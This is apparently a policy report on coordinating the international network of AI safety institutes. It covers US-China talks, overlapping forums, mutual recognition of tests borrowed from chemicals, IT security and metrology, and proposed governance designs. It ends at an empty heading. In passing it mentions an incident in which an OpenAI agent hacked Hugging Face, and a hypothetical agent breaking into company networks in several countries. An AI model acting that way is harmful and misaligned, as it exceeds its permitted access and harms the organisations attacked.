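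Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America pointed out that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement.

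The incident channel could leave other members of the Network uninformed. If a Chinese developer lost control of an agent that then broke into company networks in several countries, Beijing could warn Washington, but no published rule would require Washington to warn Tokyo or London. The Seoul Statement listed monitoring safety incidents as something the institutes might do together, but the Network has no known alert system of its own. It is also unclear whether the American centre that belongs to the Network has any part in the channel. Bessent, who has spoken for the American side, runs a different department.

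The talks on testing could have a larger effect in the long run. If American and Chinese officials agreed on how to test models before release, their method would apply to most of the leading developers. The other nine members might then have to choose between adopting a method they didn't help write and keeping one that the most important companies don't use.

Still, a direct channel is better than no contact. Two governments can agree on an emergency procedure faster than eleven could, and Jessop's own advice allows for a small, closed group alongside a larger one. The arrangement would work better if the United States promised to pass on any warning that affected another member, with the technical details removed if necessary.

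### Other bodies with overlapping work

Several larger organisations also deal with the risks of advanced AI. In the table, a dash means no formal link with the Network is publicly known.

| Body | What it does | Where it overlaps | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Forty experts summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects once a year | Evidence about risks | – |
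| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, companies and civil society discuss AI policy | Shared approaches to safety | – |
| OECD | Advises governments, tracks AI incidents and collects companies' reports under the G7 code | Incidents, risk management | – |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Offers developers a voluntary code of conduct, which includes testing | Tests before and after release | – (five of the seven countries are also Network members) |
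| ISO and IEC | Write voluntary international standards through a joint committee on AI | Test methods and terms | – |
| AI summits | Bring leaders, companies and researchers together, most recently in New Delhi | Political priorities for safety | Origin: leaders proposed the network in Seoul |
| International AI Safety Report | Scientists summarise evidence on general-purpose AI | Evidence about capabilities and risks | Through one member: the British institute provides its secretariat |

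These bodies have different members. China and India can speak at the UN but not in the Network. Germany and Italy belong to the G7 but not to the Network, while Singapore and Kenya are in the Network but in neither the G7 nor the OECD. A question that the Network can't discuss with the relevant countries can usually go to another forum, but no forum has both all the relevant countries and the technical staff.

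In 2024, before the Network had met, The Future Society's *Safer together* recommended that the institutes give the OECD technical help with monitoring incidents and the G7 code. It advised them to work with the UN more selectively, to keep their independence and technical focus. It also warned the UN against giving the institutes so much influence that countries without an institute lost theirs. Nobody seems to have turned these proposals into a standing arrangement.

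A missing link probably matters most for standards. A government can cite an ISO standard in a law or a contract much more easily than a guidance document from an informal network. But if the ISO and IEC committee and the Network define a term such as "robustness" differently, an evaluator who follows one definition may not meet the other. Meetings held close together make coordination harder. The BSI attended an international meeting on AI safety standards in Seoul in December, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. This was probably the AI standards summit that ISO, IEC and the UN's telecommunications agency held in Seoul in December 2025, the same month that the Network met in San Diego.

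### Two summaries of the same research

The clearest case of duplicated work is the yearly assessment of the science. The International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and ways to make it safer, according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026). The UN panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, must also summarise existing research for governments every year. Neither is supposed to carry out new tests.

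The UN panel also covers AI's opportunities and its wider effects on societies, while the Report concentrates on general-purpose systems. But both must assess how strong the evidence is that a model can help with a cyberattack, and they will rely on many of the same papers, including some from the institutes.

If both panels read the same faulty study, they may repeat its mistake, just as two institutes using the same method may make the same error. The second summary is therefore a weak check on the first. The Report could assess the technical evidence, and the UN panel could start from its conclusions. But governments that trust the UN more may not accept a summary whose secretariat is inside the British government, so for them a second assessment adds legitimacy even if it adds little to the science.

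### Who aligns them

No organisation has the job of keeping these efforts consistent. Britain coordinates the Network, but nothing public suggests this role includes negotiating with the OECD or the standards committees. The AI Security Institute wrote after the Seoul meeting that progress would need coordination between institutes, standards bodies and countries, and called this "precisely the collaboration the Network exists to advance". It didn't announce an agreement with any of those bodies or name anyone responsible for reaching one.

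The UN has the broadest membership and could invite everyone to the same meeting, but it can't tell the G7 or ISO what to do. The OECD has the staff and the experience with AI policy, though neither China nor India is a member. Any of these bodies could offer to keep a public list of who is writing what, which would be a modest start and wouldn't require anyone to give up control.

Most of the alignment therefore has to happen inside each country. Bitkom wants the German institute to work with foreign institutes and the AI Office, build on the G7's efforts, and contribute to ISO standards. If the same few people attend all these meetings, they will notice when two drafts contradict each other. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* quotes Kevin Baum, one of the researchers behind another proposal for the institute, warning against "another centre" that would add to fragmentation.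 Baum wanted an umbrella organisation connected to standards bodies, companies, scientists and public authorities.

This can work for a country with a large institute, but it is much harder for a small institute like Japan's, which also has tests to run. It also fails when different parts of a government handle different forums. That seems to be happening in the United States, where NIST drafts guidance for evaluators while the treasury secretary is the spokesman for the talks with China.

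The Network and neighbouring forums therefore meet the condition for Jessop's fourth failure, in which partnerships work on linked issues but nobody coordinates them. The failure itself is harder to demonstrate, because there is no clear public example yet of two of these forums issuing incompatible guidance. The problems so far are duplicated work and inconsistent vocabulary.

Incidents are most likely to cause a real conflict. The EU AI Act has its own definition of a serious incident, the OECD has published a common framework for reporting incidents, and the United States and China haven't said publicly what their channel is for. After an accident like the one in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, one government might have to report it, another might keep it secret, and a third might learn about it from the news.

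## Mutual recognition of tests in chemicals, IT security and metrology

Chemical regulators, IT security agencies and national measurement laboratories faced repeated tests and inconsistent definitions long before the AI institutes did, and they had no world authority to help them either. Each group adopted a form of mutual recognition, an agreement that one country accepts test results or certificates from another.

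### Chemicals

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide in ten countries has to convince ten governments that it is safe enough. If each government required its own animal studies, the company would pay ten times for the same information. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) is meant to prevent this. It requires members to accept foreign test data for their assessments if the laboratory followed common rules for running the test and organising the work.

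The more than 160 OECD Test Guidelines describe how to test such things as a chemical's effects on health and how it breaks down in the environment. The rules on organising the work are called Good Laboratory Practice. Each study has one named director, who is responsible for it and signs a written plan. The staff record any departure from the plan, the laboratory keeps the raw data, and people who don't work on the study check that everyone has followed the rules. The Network gives AI evaluators some similar advice, but a chemical laboratory must follow these rules if it wants foreign governments to accept its results.

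Members must accept the study but decide for themselves what the results mean, so one government can ban a pesticide that another allows based on the same data. According to the OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data*, the duty to accept the data is legally binding on every member that didn't abstain when the OECD adopted it.

A second OECD act, from 1989, requires each member to inspect its own laboratories and audit their studies, as the Government of Canada explains. Other countries then check the national inspection programmes. The OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* reports that each programme has an on-site evaluation every ten years. In 2022 the evaluators visited seven programmes, including those of India and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

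A country without a successful evaluation must accept other countries' data, but no country has to accept its data in return. Seven OECD members, including Chile and Iceland, are in this position, according to the OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes which participate in the Mutual Acceptance Data*. Seven countries outside the OECD have joined fully, including India and Brazil, which are not members of the AI Network.

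The OECD estimates that its Mutual Acceptance of Data system saves more than €309 million a year. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* gives the calculation as €317.9 million in savings minus €8.8 million in costs. Laboratories also need 32,702 fewer animals a year to test new industrial chemicals. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* gave an earlier estimate of about €177 million a year, using data from 2006 to 2008.

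These figures probably overstate what governments and companies save by accepting foreign tests. They cover the OECD's whole programme on chemical safety, which also provides common report formats and computer methods for predicting a chemical's properties. Much of the data came from surveys of governments and industries that benefit from the programme. Even so, the estimated savings are 36 times the costs, so they could be much too high and the real savings would still exceed the costs.

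The system is vulnerable to fraud. RQA, a professional association for research quality, describes a case in which someone copied a British laboratory's report templates, filled them with data, and presented the results as the work of the laboratory, which was not involved. The organisation that submitted the reports was outside the UK, so the British inspectors had no jurisdiction over it, but they could still warn every country in the system to reject the data.

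### IT security

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A developer states what its product protects against, a laboratory tests the claim, and a national body issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), other members accept the certificate, so the developer doesn't need a new one in each country.

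The previous arrangement, from May 2000, covered certificates up to level 4 on a seven-level scale. The level shows how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure the product is. Two firewalls could both have level 4 certificates even if one company had claimed protection against skilled attackers and the other only against careless users. A buyer who compared the levels would think the products were equally good. Laboratories in different countries could also interpret the same requirement differently, and more thorough examinations depended more on their judgement.

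In 2014 the members narrowed what they would recognise because they wanted comparable, reproducible and affordable results. Under the new limits, described in the BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, members recognise ordinary certificates only up to level 2, with an addition for how the developer fixes flaws. They recognise higher levels if the laboratory strictly followed a "collaborative protection profile", a list of requirements that experts from several countries have written for one type of product. Every firewall certified under a firewall profile, for example, has met the same requirements. A company can still write its own, easier set of claims, but members will then recognise its certificate only up to level 2.

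These profiles need constant maintenance. Common Criteria's *News and Events* reports that in late 2025 the group responsible for hard-drive encryption used the software site GitHub to invite public comments on changes to its tests. Product types without a profile remain at level 2.

Some members issue certificates, while others only accept them. Cyprus, for example, joined in August 2025 as a "certificate consuming" member. Before a country can issue recognised certificates, experts from other members watch its national body handle a real case, and they repeat the check periodically. Members can refuse to rely on a foreign certificate for a product that will protect classified information.

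There doesn't seem to be a public estimate of the CCRA's savings like the OECD's estimate for chemicals. The CCRA's main failure, which led to the reform, was that for 14 years its members had promised to accept certificates that looked alike but could mean quite different things.

### Metrology

Metrology is the science of measurement. Most industrial countries have a national laboratory that maintains the country's most accurate standards for mass, voltage, time and other quantities, and other laboratories calibrate their instruments against these standards. If the French and Japanese standards for the kilogram differed, measurements made in one country would not match those made in the other, which would cause problems for exporters in both.

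The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) drew up *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), an arrangement that directors of these laboratories began signing in October 1999. It is not binding in national or international law, and a laboratory can leave with six months' notice. But the CIPM works under a treaty, the Metre Convention, and decides disputes that the laboratories can't settle. The AI Network has no similar body to settle disputes, even over technical questions.

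Recognition depends on "key comparisons", in which several laboratories measure the same thing. For example, one laboratory might send a metal weight around the others. Each reports the mass it measured and how uncertain the result is. The organisers work out a reference value, and a public database shows how far each named laboratory's result was from it. A laboratory must also have a system for checking the quality of its work. It must submit a list of what it can measure, and how accurately, which its peers review.

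The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which coordinates the system, explains the rules in the BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021). Several of them prevent laboratories from adjusting their results to fit in:

- The plan for the comparison includes the method for calculating the reference value, so nobody can choose a convenient one afterwards.
- A result without an uncertainty doesn't count.
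- If a result looks odd, the organisers ask the laboratory to check for numerical errors, but they don't tell it how large the anomaly is or whether the result is too high or too low.
- A laboratory can't withdraw a bad result unless the cause lay elsewhere, such as damage to the object that everyone measured.

A laboratory whose result is too far from the reference value can stay in the system by withdrawing the service in question or declaring a larger uncertainty. If it doesn't solve the problem within six months, its regional organisation must ask for the relevant database entries to be greyed out.

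The arrangement has grown from laboratories in 38 countries to 258 institutes, according to the BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021). Of these, 106 are signatories and the other 152 take part through them. If every pair of signatories needed its own agreement, there would be 5,565 agreements.

The main weakness of the CIPM MRA is the amount of work it requires. By 2016 there were almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 entries on what laboratories could measure, and the CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016) noted that this required significant resources. The OECD's *BIPM review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA* reports that the members had carried out most of the resulting reforms by the end of 2018.

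### The CIPM method and the Network's pilot

In the Network's 2024 pilot, three institutes gave the same model the SQuAD2.0 reading test but used different prompts. Their scores show what would happen if the AI institutes copied the CIPM method.

The CIPM describes each laboratory's result by its deviation from the reference value and the uncertainty of that deviation. The deviation is

dᵢ = xᵢ − x_ref,

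where xᵢ is the laboratory's result and x_ref is the reference value. The uncertainty is a margin at 95% confidence, usually about two standard errors. If the reference value is the ordinary mean of the three scores, it is (77.5 + 73.3 + 82.7) / 3 = 77.8.

| Institute | SQuAD2.0 score | Deviation from 77.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 77.5 (no margin given) | −0.3 |
| UK | 73.3 ± 0.4 | −4.5 |
| US | 82.7 ± 0.3 | +4.9 |

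Singapore looks almost perfect and the other two look inaccurate only because Singapore's prompt worked better than the British one and worse than the American one, which put its score close to the mean. The mean also depends on who takes part. If two more institutes had used the American prompt and got the American score, the mean would have risen to 79.8 and the British deviation would have been −6.5, although the British team had done nothing differently.

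With only three institutes, a mistake by one shifts the mean enough to distort the others' results. On GSM8K, the pilot's maths test, a marking fault and a limit on answer length lowered Singapore's first score to 89.9. This brought the mean down to 93.7, which left the American team 2.7 points above it. After Singapore corrected its score to 96.2, the mean rose to 95.8 and the American deviation fell to 0.6 points.

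Giving more weight to the more precise result, as metrologists often do, wouldn't help here. If the margins on SQuAD2.0 are standard errors, the American score would count almost twice as much as the British one, and the weighted mean would be 79.3. The margins are small because the test has thousands of questions, but they don't include the effect of the prompt, which made far more difference than the choice of questions.

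Singapore's missing margin of error is a problem for all three institutes because Singapore's score is part of the mean. Without that margin, nobody can calculate the uncertainty of the mean or of any deviation from it. Under the BIPM's rules, Singapore's result would be incomplete and the organisers would leave it out.

The CIPM allows laboratories to compare results in pairs when a reference value isn't appropriate. For the British and American scores this works well, since they differ by 9.4 points with a margin of about 1.0. Singapore's comparisons depend on the missing number:

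| Pair | Difference | Margin if Singapore's standard error is 0.4 | Margin if it is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Singapore | 5.2 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Singapore and UK | 4.2 | 1.1 | 6.1 |

If Singapore used the whole test, its standard error could plausibly be 0.4, and its score would clearly differ from both the British and the American scores. If it used only a couple of hundred questions, its standard error could plausibly be 3, and its score would be consistent with both, even though the British and American scores clearly differ from each other.

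The main problem is that the institutes didn't measure the same thing, and a better calculation can't solve that. The British team measured how well the model reads when it gets simple instructions, while the American team came closer to measuring how well it can read. Metrologists would treat these as two different quantities, like the weight of a suitcase empty and full, and wouldn't calculate a single reference value for both.

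If the institutes agree to measure performance with a particular prompt, they should all use it. Their scores should then be nearly the same, so it makes sense to average them, and a large deviation probably means someone made a mistake.

If the goal is to measure the model's best performance, the reference should be the highest valid score rather than the mean, even when every team works carefully. A poor prompt makes a team's score too low, but no team can honestly score much higher than the model is capable of. The deviations from the highest valid score are 0 for the US, −5.2 for Singapore and −9.4 for the UK. They estimate how much performance each team failed to bring out, although the UK team wasn't trying to find the maximum.

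Under the BIPM's rule on odd results, the pilot's organisers would have asked Singapore to check its 89.9 on GSM8K without showing it the other teams' scores, code or logs. Singapore might still have found the fault. If it hadn't, the organisers would have published 89.9 under its name, and Singapore could only have asked for a new comparison later. This procedure would have been less pleasant for Singapore, but it would have shown the other members how accurate Singapore's tests were when it worked alone, which they need to know before they rely on them.

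The BIPM doesn't normally accept pilot studies as enough evidence for recognition. By that standard, the Network hasn't yet run a comparison that would justify one institute accepting another's scores.

### Which parts would work for AI

Mutual recognition saves work when several governments require the same test. Most governments in the Network don't require developers to have their models tested, so a developer gains little if those governments accept a foreign result. The EU is the exception, so a company might avoid a second test if the European AI Office accepted a British one as evidence under the AI Act. The United States has no equivalent requirement that a European test could satisfy.

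Institutes could still save work by relying on one another's tests. But AI models differ from pesticides and metal weights in ways that make some parts of the three arrangements hard to copy.

An AI developer may replace a model a few months after an institute tests it, whereas a pesticide study remains useful for years because the chemical stays the same. A CIPM comparison would be much too slow for AI models, since the object may travel between laboratories for up to 18 months and the results normally take about three years. Recognising the testers in advance would therefore make more sense than recognising each result after a long review. The institutes could compare their methods on an older open-weight model and then rely on one another's tests of new models.

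An open-weight model would suit such a comparison because testers can download identical copies, whereas metrologists have to insure their objects, take them through customs and sometimes carry them by hand. The pilot teams warned that hardware and compressed versions of a model can affect results, so testers would still have to agree on how to run it.

A good result in one comparison is evidence of only some of an institute's abilities, so the BIPM asks organisers to state which ones the comparison supports, or "how far the light shines". An institute that can measure reading accurately may be bad at testing whether an agent can break into a company network. The Network would need separate comparisons for hacking, biology and agents, and would need to repeat them as methods changed. With only ten members, it should choose a few important abilities rather than attempt anything like the CIPM's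 24,000 entries.

The OECD can publish its chemical test guidelines without affecting the results, but an AI model can learn the answers to a test if the questions get into its training data. The Network could publish the procedure and the marking rules but keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly. The CCRA's shared profiles would then be useful for AI, since a profile for hacking tests could specify the tools, the number of attempts and the kinds of task without including the tasks themselves. Someone would have to check that two secret sets of tasks were equally difficult, which the institutes could do by running both on the same older models.

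Test results depend on the testers' effort. Good Laboratory Practice can't make testers more imaginative in writing prompts, but its rules on records would let other institutes see how long they had worked, what they had tried and when they had departed from their plan. The pilot teams' suggestion to register plans in advance is close to what chemical laboratories already do. A profile could also set a minimum amount of elicitation, which the Network's guidance doesn't.

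**Some findings are secret.** The CIPM arrangement relies on openness, and the BIPM's *CIPM MRA Review* (2015) notes that anyone can see the participants' names, reports and results. That openness won't work for a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Certificates are more suitable, because an institute can state that it ran a test and give the overall result without revealing the details. Other members would need a reason to believe the certificate, so they could send observers to watch the institute test a harmless ability with the same procedures, much as CCRA members observe one another's certification bodies. The observers wouldn't learn any secrets, but they couldn't be sure the institute worked equally well on the secret test.

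The OECD's distinction between accepting data and accepting a conclusion is the easiest part to copy. The European AI Office could accept an American test score and still decide that the model needs more safeguards, while the American government could accept the same score and do nothing. Both would be working from the same score, even if they still disagreed about regulation.

Checks between governments should also work for AI, but they would have to happen far more often than once every ten years. Mutual recognition would still have to allow some independent tests, since a second method can find dangers that the first one misses. Metrologists occasionally repeat one another's work to compare results, so that they don't have to repeat every routine measurement, and AI institutes could do the same.

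### Proposals for AI tests

The most direct proposal so far concerns Britain and the EU. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead* (March 2025) suggests that the British institute and the European AI Office jointly study how to set and measure risk thresholds, the points at which a model becomes too dangerous without further safeguards. They would then align their methods for "mutual risk measurement recognition". The paper also proposes compatible definitions of an AI incident and a common registry for reporting incidents, which would exclude especially sensitive ones.

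If this proposal means that both sides would use the same thresholds, it is more ambitious than the OECD's system for chemicals, which only requires regulators to accept the data. It would be easier for Britain and the EU to begin by recognising each other's measurements and leave the thresholds to each government, particularly because the Commission can now fine companies and the British institute can't.

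*A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site in 2026, argues more cautiously that reliable, standardised evaluations could help different countries' rules work together and make it easier for new companies to enter the market. Mutual recognition requires standardised tests, but a government can use a standard test and still insist on running it itself.

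CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for a US-led forum to set standards and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports an American standards body. A US-led approach could produce common methods faster than negotiation among ten members, but the other members would adopt American tests with no assurance that the United States would accept theirs. CEPA also reports that the United States has used a classified process to benchmark models since June. Other governments can't check classified results by any of the methods that chemists, IT security agencies and metrologists use.

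The Network hasn't announced a plan for mutual recognition. In February 2026 its members were still discussing what information to share, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). The guidance UK AISI presented in July is the closest they have come to common test guidelines, but it is voluntary and doesn't oblige anyone to accept a result. Without a new agreement, the members could take a small step towards recognition by comparing their tests of one clearly defined ability under the BIPM's rules.

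## Proposed designs: secretariat, lead institute, tiers

Such a comparison would need an organiser. Metrologists have the BIPM, but the AI Network has no equivalent. In 2024, before the members first met, several researchers proposed designs for a central organiser.

### Three ways to run a network

In *Modes of Network Governance*, Provan and Kenis distinguish three ways independent organisations can run a network. Under shared governance, the members make all the decisions together and divide the administrative work. Alternatively, one member can act as the lead organisation and coordinate the main activities and decisions, as a hospital might do for local health services. The third option is a separate administrative body whose only job is to run the network. This body may be one person or an office with a director and a board.

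Provan and Kenis don't think any of these is best everywhere. They expect each to work under different conditions:

| Form | Trust | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for network-level skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Widespread | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Sparse, centred on the lead | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Separate body | Moderately widespread | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

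Shared governance depends more on most members trusting one another than on deep trust between any two of them. Widespread trust gets harder to achieve as a network grows, because n members form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Six members form 15 pairs, eight form 28 and ten form 45, whereas a lead organisation in a network of ten deals with only nine partners. Provan and Kenis suggest that shared governance works best with fewer than six to eight members, a range they take from research on small groups. They say that widespread trust can raise it.

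Members can have different goals as long as they agree on the network's purpose. Network-level skills are those that the network needs but its members may not have, such as raising money, checking quality or settling conflicts. The network needs these skills more when members depend heavily on one another's work or when outsiders make demands on the whole group.

*Modes of network governance revisited* (van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 184 studies and found thin evidence for these conditions. Only six studies considered all four conditions, and their results were mixed. The review linked effective networks to lead organisations and separate bodies more often than to shared governance. But among studies of networks with just one of the three forms, 85 covered a lead organisation or a separate body and 12 covered shared governance, so researchers had far more chances to find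 successes in the first group.

### Where the Network fits

At first the Network mostly had shared governance. CSIS described its leadership in 2024 as horizontal, with members deciding by consensus or opting in to what they liked. The American institute became chair, but Adan and colleagues noted that the British and American institutes already did a secretariat's work informally, with help from agencies such as the US State Department. This work included organising meetings, giving advice and passing on information.

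The Network has moved closer to having a lead organisation since the UK became coordinator in December 2025. But a lead organisation in Provan and Kenis's sense also handles the key decisions, and the UK has no known power to do that. Provan and Kenis allow for mixtures like this, in which one member does some of the governing and leaves the rest to the group.

Three of the four conditions suit a lead organisation fairly well. The network has ten members, which is a moderate number. They agree that tests should be sound but don't agree on what governments should do with the results. Writing guidance takes some shared skills, though not many.

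Trust should centre on the lead institute, but the White House's request in September 2026 delayed that institute's own access to new models. American testers may trust their British colleagues completely, but they don't control such requests. A lead organisation is also usually the most powerful member, whereas in the AI Network the US government has more influence over the developers than the British coordinator does.

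Provan and Kenis doubt that a lead organisation can hold a network together for long when members only partly agree on its goals. When a network changes form, they expect it to move from shared governance to a lead organisation or a separate body, or from a lead organisation to a separate body. They think a move back to shared governance is unlikely, because leaders become established and networks that have grown seldom shrink. If they are right, the members should choose carefully, because they may not be able to undo the choice.

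### The proposals of 2024

The most detailed plan came from Adan and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They proposed a small secretariat with permanent posts for the countries with the most developed institutes, probably the UK and the US, and one to three posts that would rotate among the other core members. The secretariat would relieve individual institutes of the organising work and give outsiders someone to contact, without becoming a centre of power. If terms lasted a year, each of the other eight members would serve once every eight years if there were one rotating post, or about every three years if there were three.

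Adan and colleagues also proposed three tiers of membership:

- Core members would have an established institute and good cybersecurity. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything that the members shared.
- Associate members would have newer programmes, or would be countries that the core members hesitated to work with closely, such as China. They would join working groups and see some of the material, but not vote.
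- Observers could include companies, universities and international organisations. They would contribute to particular projects.

The tiers were meant to let more countries in without exposing sensitive work or slowing it down. Working groups had a similar purpose. They would let a few interested members do more than the full network might if all ten members had to agree on every project. Some groups would be permanent and others would end with their project, so that a failed experiment with a new partner wouldn't last long. Joint funding would pay for the secretariat and help poorer members take part. Contributions could be voluntary at first and might later depend on the size of each country's economy.

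Under the plan, individual governments would arrange access to unreleased models through agreements with individual developers. Adan and colleagues thought companies would resist sharing access with the whole Network, partly because one member was a regulator. They also pointed out that the Network could not put pressure on companies, whereas the British and American governments could.

*Safer together*, by the think tank The Future Society, focuses on where a secretariat should sit and compares three options without choosing one. A secretariat that moves from country to country, as the G7's presidency does, spreads influence fairly but loses experience and may change priorities at each move. A permanent one in a single country is more stable, but other members may suspect it of bias. Placing the secretariat inside an organisation such as the OECD or the UN would bring legitimacy, legal protection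 and a way to share costs, but it would probably be slower, pay less attention to the most advanced models and find it harder to work with companies.

CSIS focused more on who deserved to lead than on offices. It argued that members who contributed more time, money and expertise should eventually have a greater say, which would reward investment in testing. It expected this to favour the United States and Britain, and urged the American government to earn the leadership by paying for it. New members would have to show that they could contribute. The weakness of giving larger contributors more say is that rich countries can buy influence, while Kenya or Singapore may contribute something valuable that costs little, such as knowledge of a language.

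Araujo, Fort and Guest also suggested tiers, but with different terms. Core members would see the most information and in return accept limits on what their institutes did, while outer members would see less and keep more freedom. Unlike voting rights, this arrangement addresses the risk that a regulator will use what it hears as evidence, because core membership could require a promise not to.

### What the members took up

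These texts are now two years old, so one can compare their advice with what happened:

| Recommendation | Source | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meet regularly, perhaps every six months | CSIS | Yes, up to the last known meeting in July |
| Develop a common approach to testing | CSIS; Adan and colleagues | Partly; guidance on automated tests exists |
| Agree on what developers' safety policies should contain | Adan and colleagues | No public sign |
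| Work in small groups | Adan and colleagues | Partly; one or two institutes led each strand of the later joint tests |
| Create a secretariat | Adan and colleagues; *Safer together* | No; the UK coordinates |
| Introduce tiers of membership | Adan and colleagues; Araujo and colleagues | No; outsiders join some events |
| Fund the Network jointly | Adan and colleagues | No |
| Publish terms for new members | *Safer together*; CSIS | No |
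| Give larger contributors more say | CSIS | No known rule |
| Leave model access to separate agreements | Adan and colleagues | Yes |

The members have mostly done the things that need no common budget and take no power from anyone. They might have done these without any advice, so the table is weak evidence of think tanks' influence. It does suggest that future proposals will meet resistance if they need a common budget or take power from someone.

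The proposals' biggest mistake was to treat the United States as a dependable leader. CSIS reported that the Biden administration had requested another $47.7 million for the American institute and related work, but the institute still gets $10 million a year. Under the IAPS plan, the United States would probably have held one of two permanent posts in 2025, when it took no part in the third joint test. The risk was already visible in the week of the launch, when SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, wrote that the American institute's future was unclear. *Safer together* also warned that political changes or diplomatic tension could stop institutes from working together.

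CSIS's idea that the members that contribute most should lead has held up better. The British institute, which had by far the largest budget of those CSIS compared, now coordinates the Network. No public record shows whether the members chose it for that reason.

### One institute for each field of risk

Another way to save work would be to give each institute the lead in one field, such as hacking or biological weapons. Three of the 2024 texts discuss something close to this, though none proposes exactly that. *Safer together* suggests that some institutes could concentrate on incidents and others on evaluations. Araujo and colleagues suggest dividing the work by national strengths, so that Japan might study the control of computing power because of its role in making chips, while Britain and Canada did research. CSIS thought fixed roles were premature because most institutes were only months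 old, though it favoured using each member's strengths later.

The joint tests have already come close to the lead-institute design. In the third, Singapore led on leaks and fraud and the UK led on hacking, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. But such roles ended with each exercise, and no institute agreed to stop its own tests in an area where another had taken the lead.

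If ten institutes each covered the same five fields, they would need 50 teams. With one lead team and one independent checking team per field, they would need only ten. If the checking team used a different method, this arrangement would keep much of the benefit of repetition.

A lead institute creates a danger that *Safer together* calls overreliance. If the other members had stopped testing for hacking and relied on the British institute, they would have lost that testing when the institute lost early access to new models in September 2026. An Australian or Canadian checker might have faced the same American request. An institute that gives up a field also loses the staff who could spot the lead's mistakes, and replacing them may take years.

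Governments would probably still run their own tests for the gravest threats, and the European AI Office needs evidence it can defend in court. Araujo and colleagues ask how information would flow between an institute that only does research and one inside a regulator, a question nobody has answered yet. They also argue that some redundancy gives society an extra line of defence.

Open-weight models would be the best place to start, because another institute could easily repeat the test if the lead institute failed. The members could try this for a year in one field and see whether any of them cancelled their own tests.

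### The designs compared

The table compares the designs on the three coordination problems (overlapping mandates, duplicated tests and differing standards) and Jessop's five failures. The entries are judgements because the Network has tried only a mixture of the first two designs.

| Design | What it would fix | What it would worsen | Who would pay or give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose network with shared governance | Political interference has little to seize; varied methods make a shared oversimplified picture less likely | Duplicated tests; poor alignment with other forums | The few institutes that do most of the work keep paying |
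| Permanent lead institute | Differing standards, because one team maintains the methods | Dependence on one government; a gap between delegates and testers at home who see the methods as foreign | The lead pays; the others accept much of its agenda |
| Small secretariat with staff from several members | Differing standards; trouble between organisations when key people leave; contact with other forums | Some delay; quarrels over permanent posts | Members lend staff; the UK gives up some control of drafting |
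| Secretariat inside the OECD or UN | Poor alignment with other forums; dependence on one government | Slow decisions; trouble over secrets and with companies | Members pay contributions and accept the host's procedures |
| Tiers of membership | Trouble over who may see secrets; exclusion of useful newcomers | A gap between delegates and governments that must follow methods they had no vote on | Outer members accept less say; core members accept security rules |
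| Lead institute for each field | Duplicated tests; differing standards within a field | A shared oversimplified picture if the lead is wrong; damage from political interference with one lead | Institutes give up tests; leads share their results |
| Central body with authority | All three problems, if governments obey | One wrong rule binds everyone; governments may reject rulings that their delegates accepted | Every government, above all the American one |

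Only the last design could settle a conflict between mandates, such as a dispute over whether European or American rules should apply to a company. The others could at most help the two sides understand each other.

The small secretariat looks like the best value. Three to five people could organise blind comparisons of test results, keep records and follow the work of the standards bodies. Lending one person would take about 0.5% of the British institute's staff but more than 3% of the Japanese institute's, which is a good reason for joint funding. Given the upheavals of 2025 and 2026, no country should have a permanent post.

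The designs can also be combined. Van den Oord and colleagues describe a study of the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates post between countries. Its members set policy in a congress and standing committees, and a separate administrative body carries it out. The AI Network could divide the work in the same way, although the postal union rests on a treaty.

### Should the Network stay loose?

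One can argue that the members should adopt none of these designs. They produced common guidance without a secretariat or a budget, and the United States stayed in a group that required little of it. A debate about votes and tiers would take time from testing and could drive a member out. *Foundations for the Future* adds that institutions are hard to change, which is a particular problem when nobody knows how AI will develop. It also warns that even a neutral "back office" can influence which members join and which projects get support, and that well-funded approaches tend to become the common position.

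The best reply is that such power also exists in a loose network, but without rules, as the UK's lead in drafting the guidance shows. Provan and Kenis also expect shared governance to wear people out, until a few members do most of the work and the network becomes more centralised without anyone deciding that it should. The joint tests moved somewhat in that direction after the pilot. A page of terms stating how long the coordinator's mandate lasts and how the coordinator can be replaced would make this power easier to check and cost almost nothing.

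### Would only a central authority be enough?

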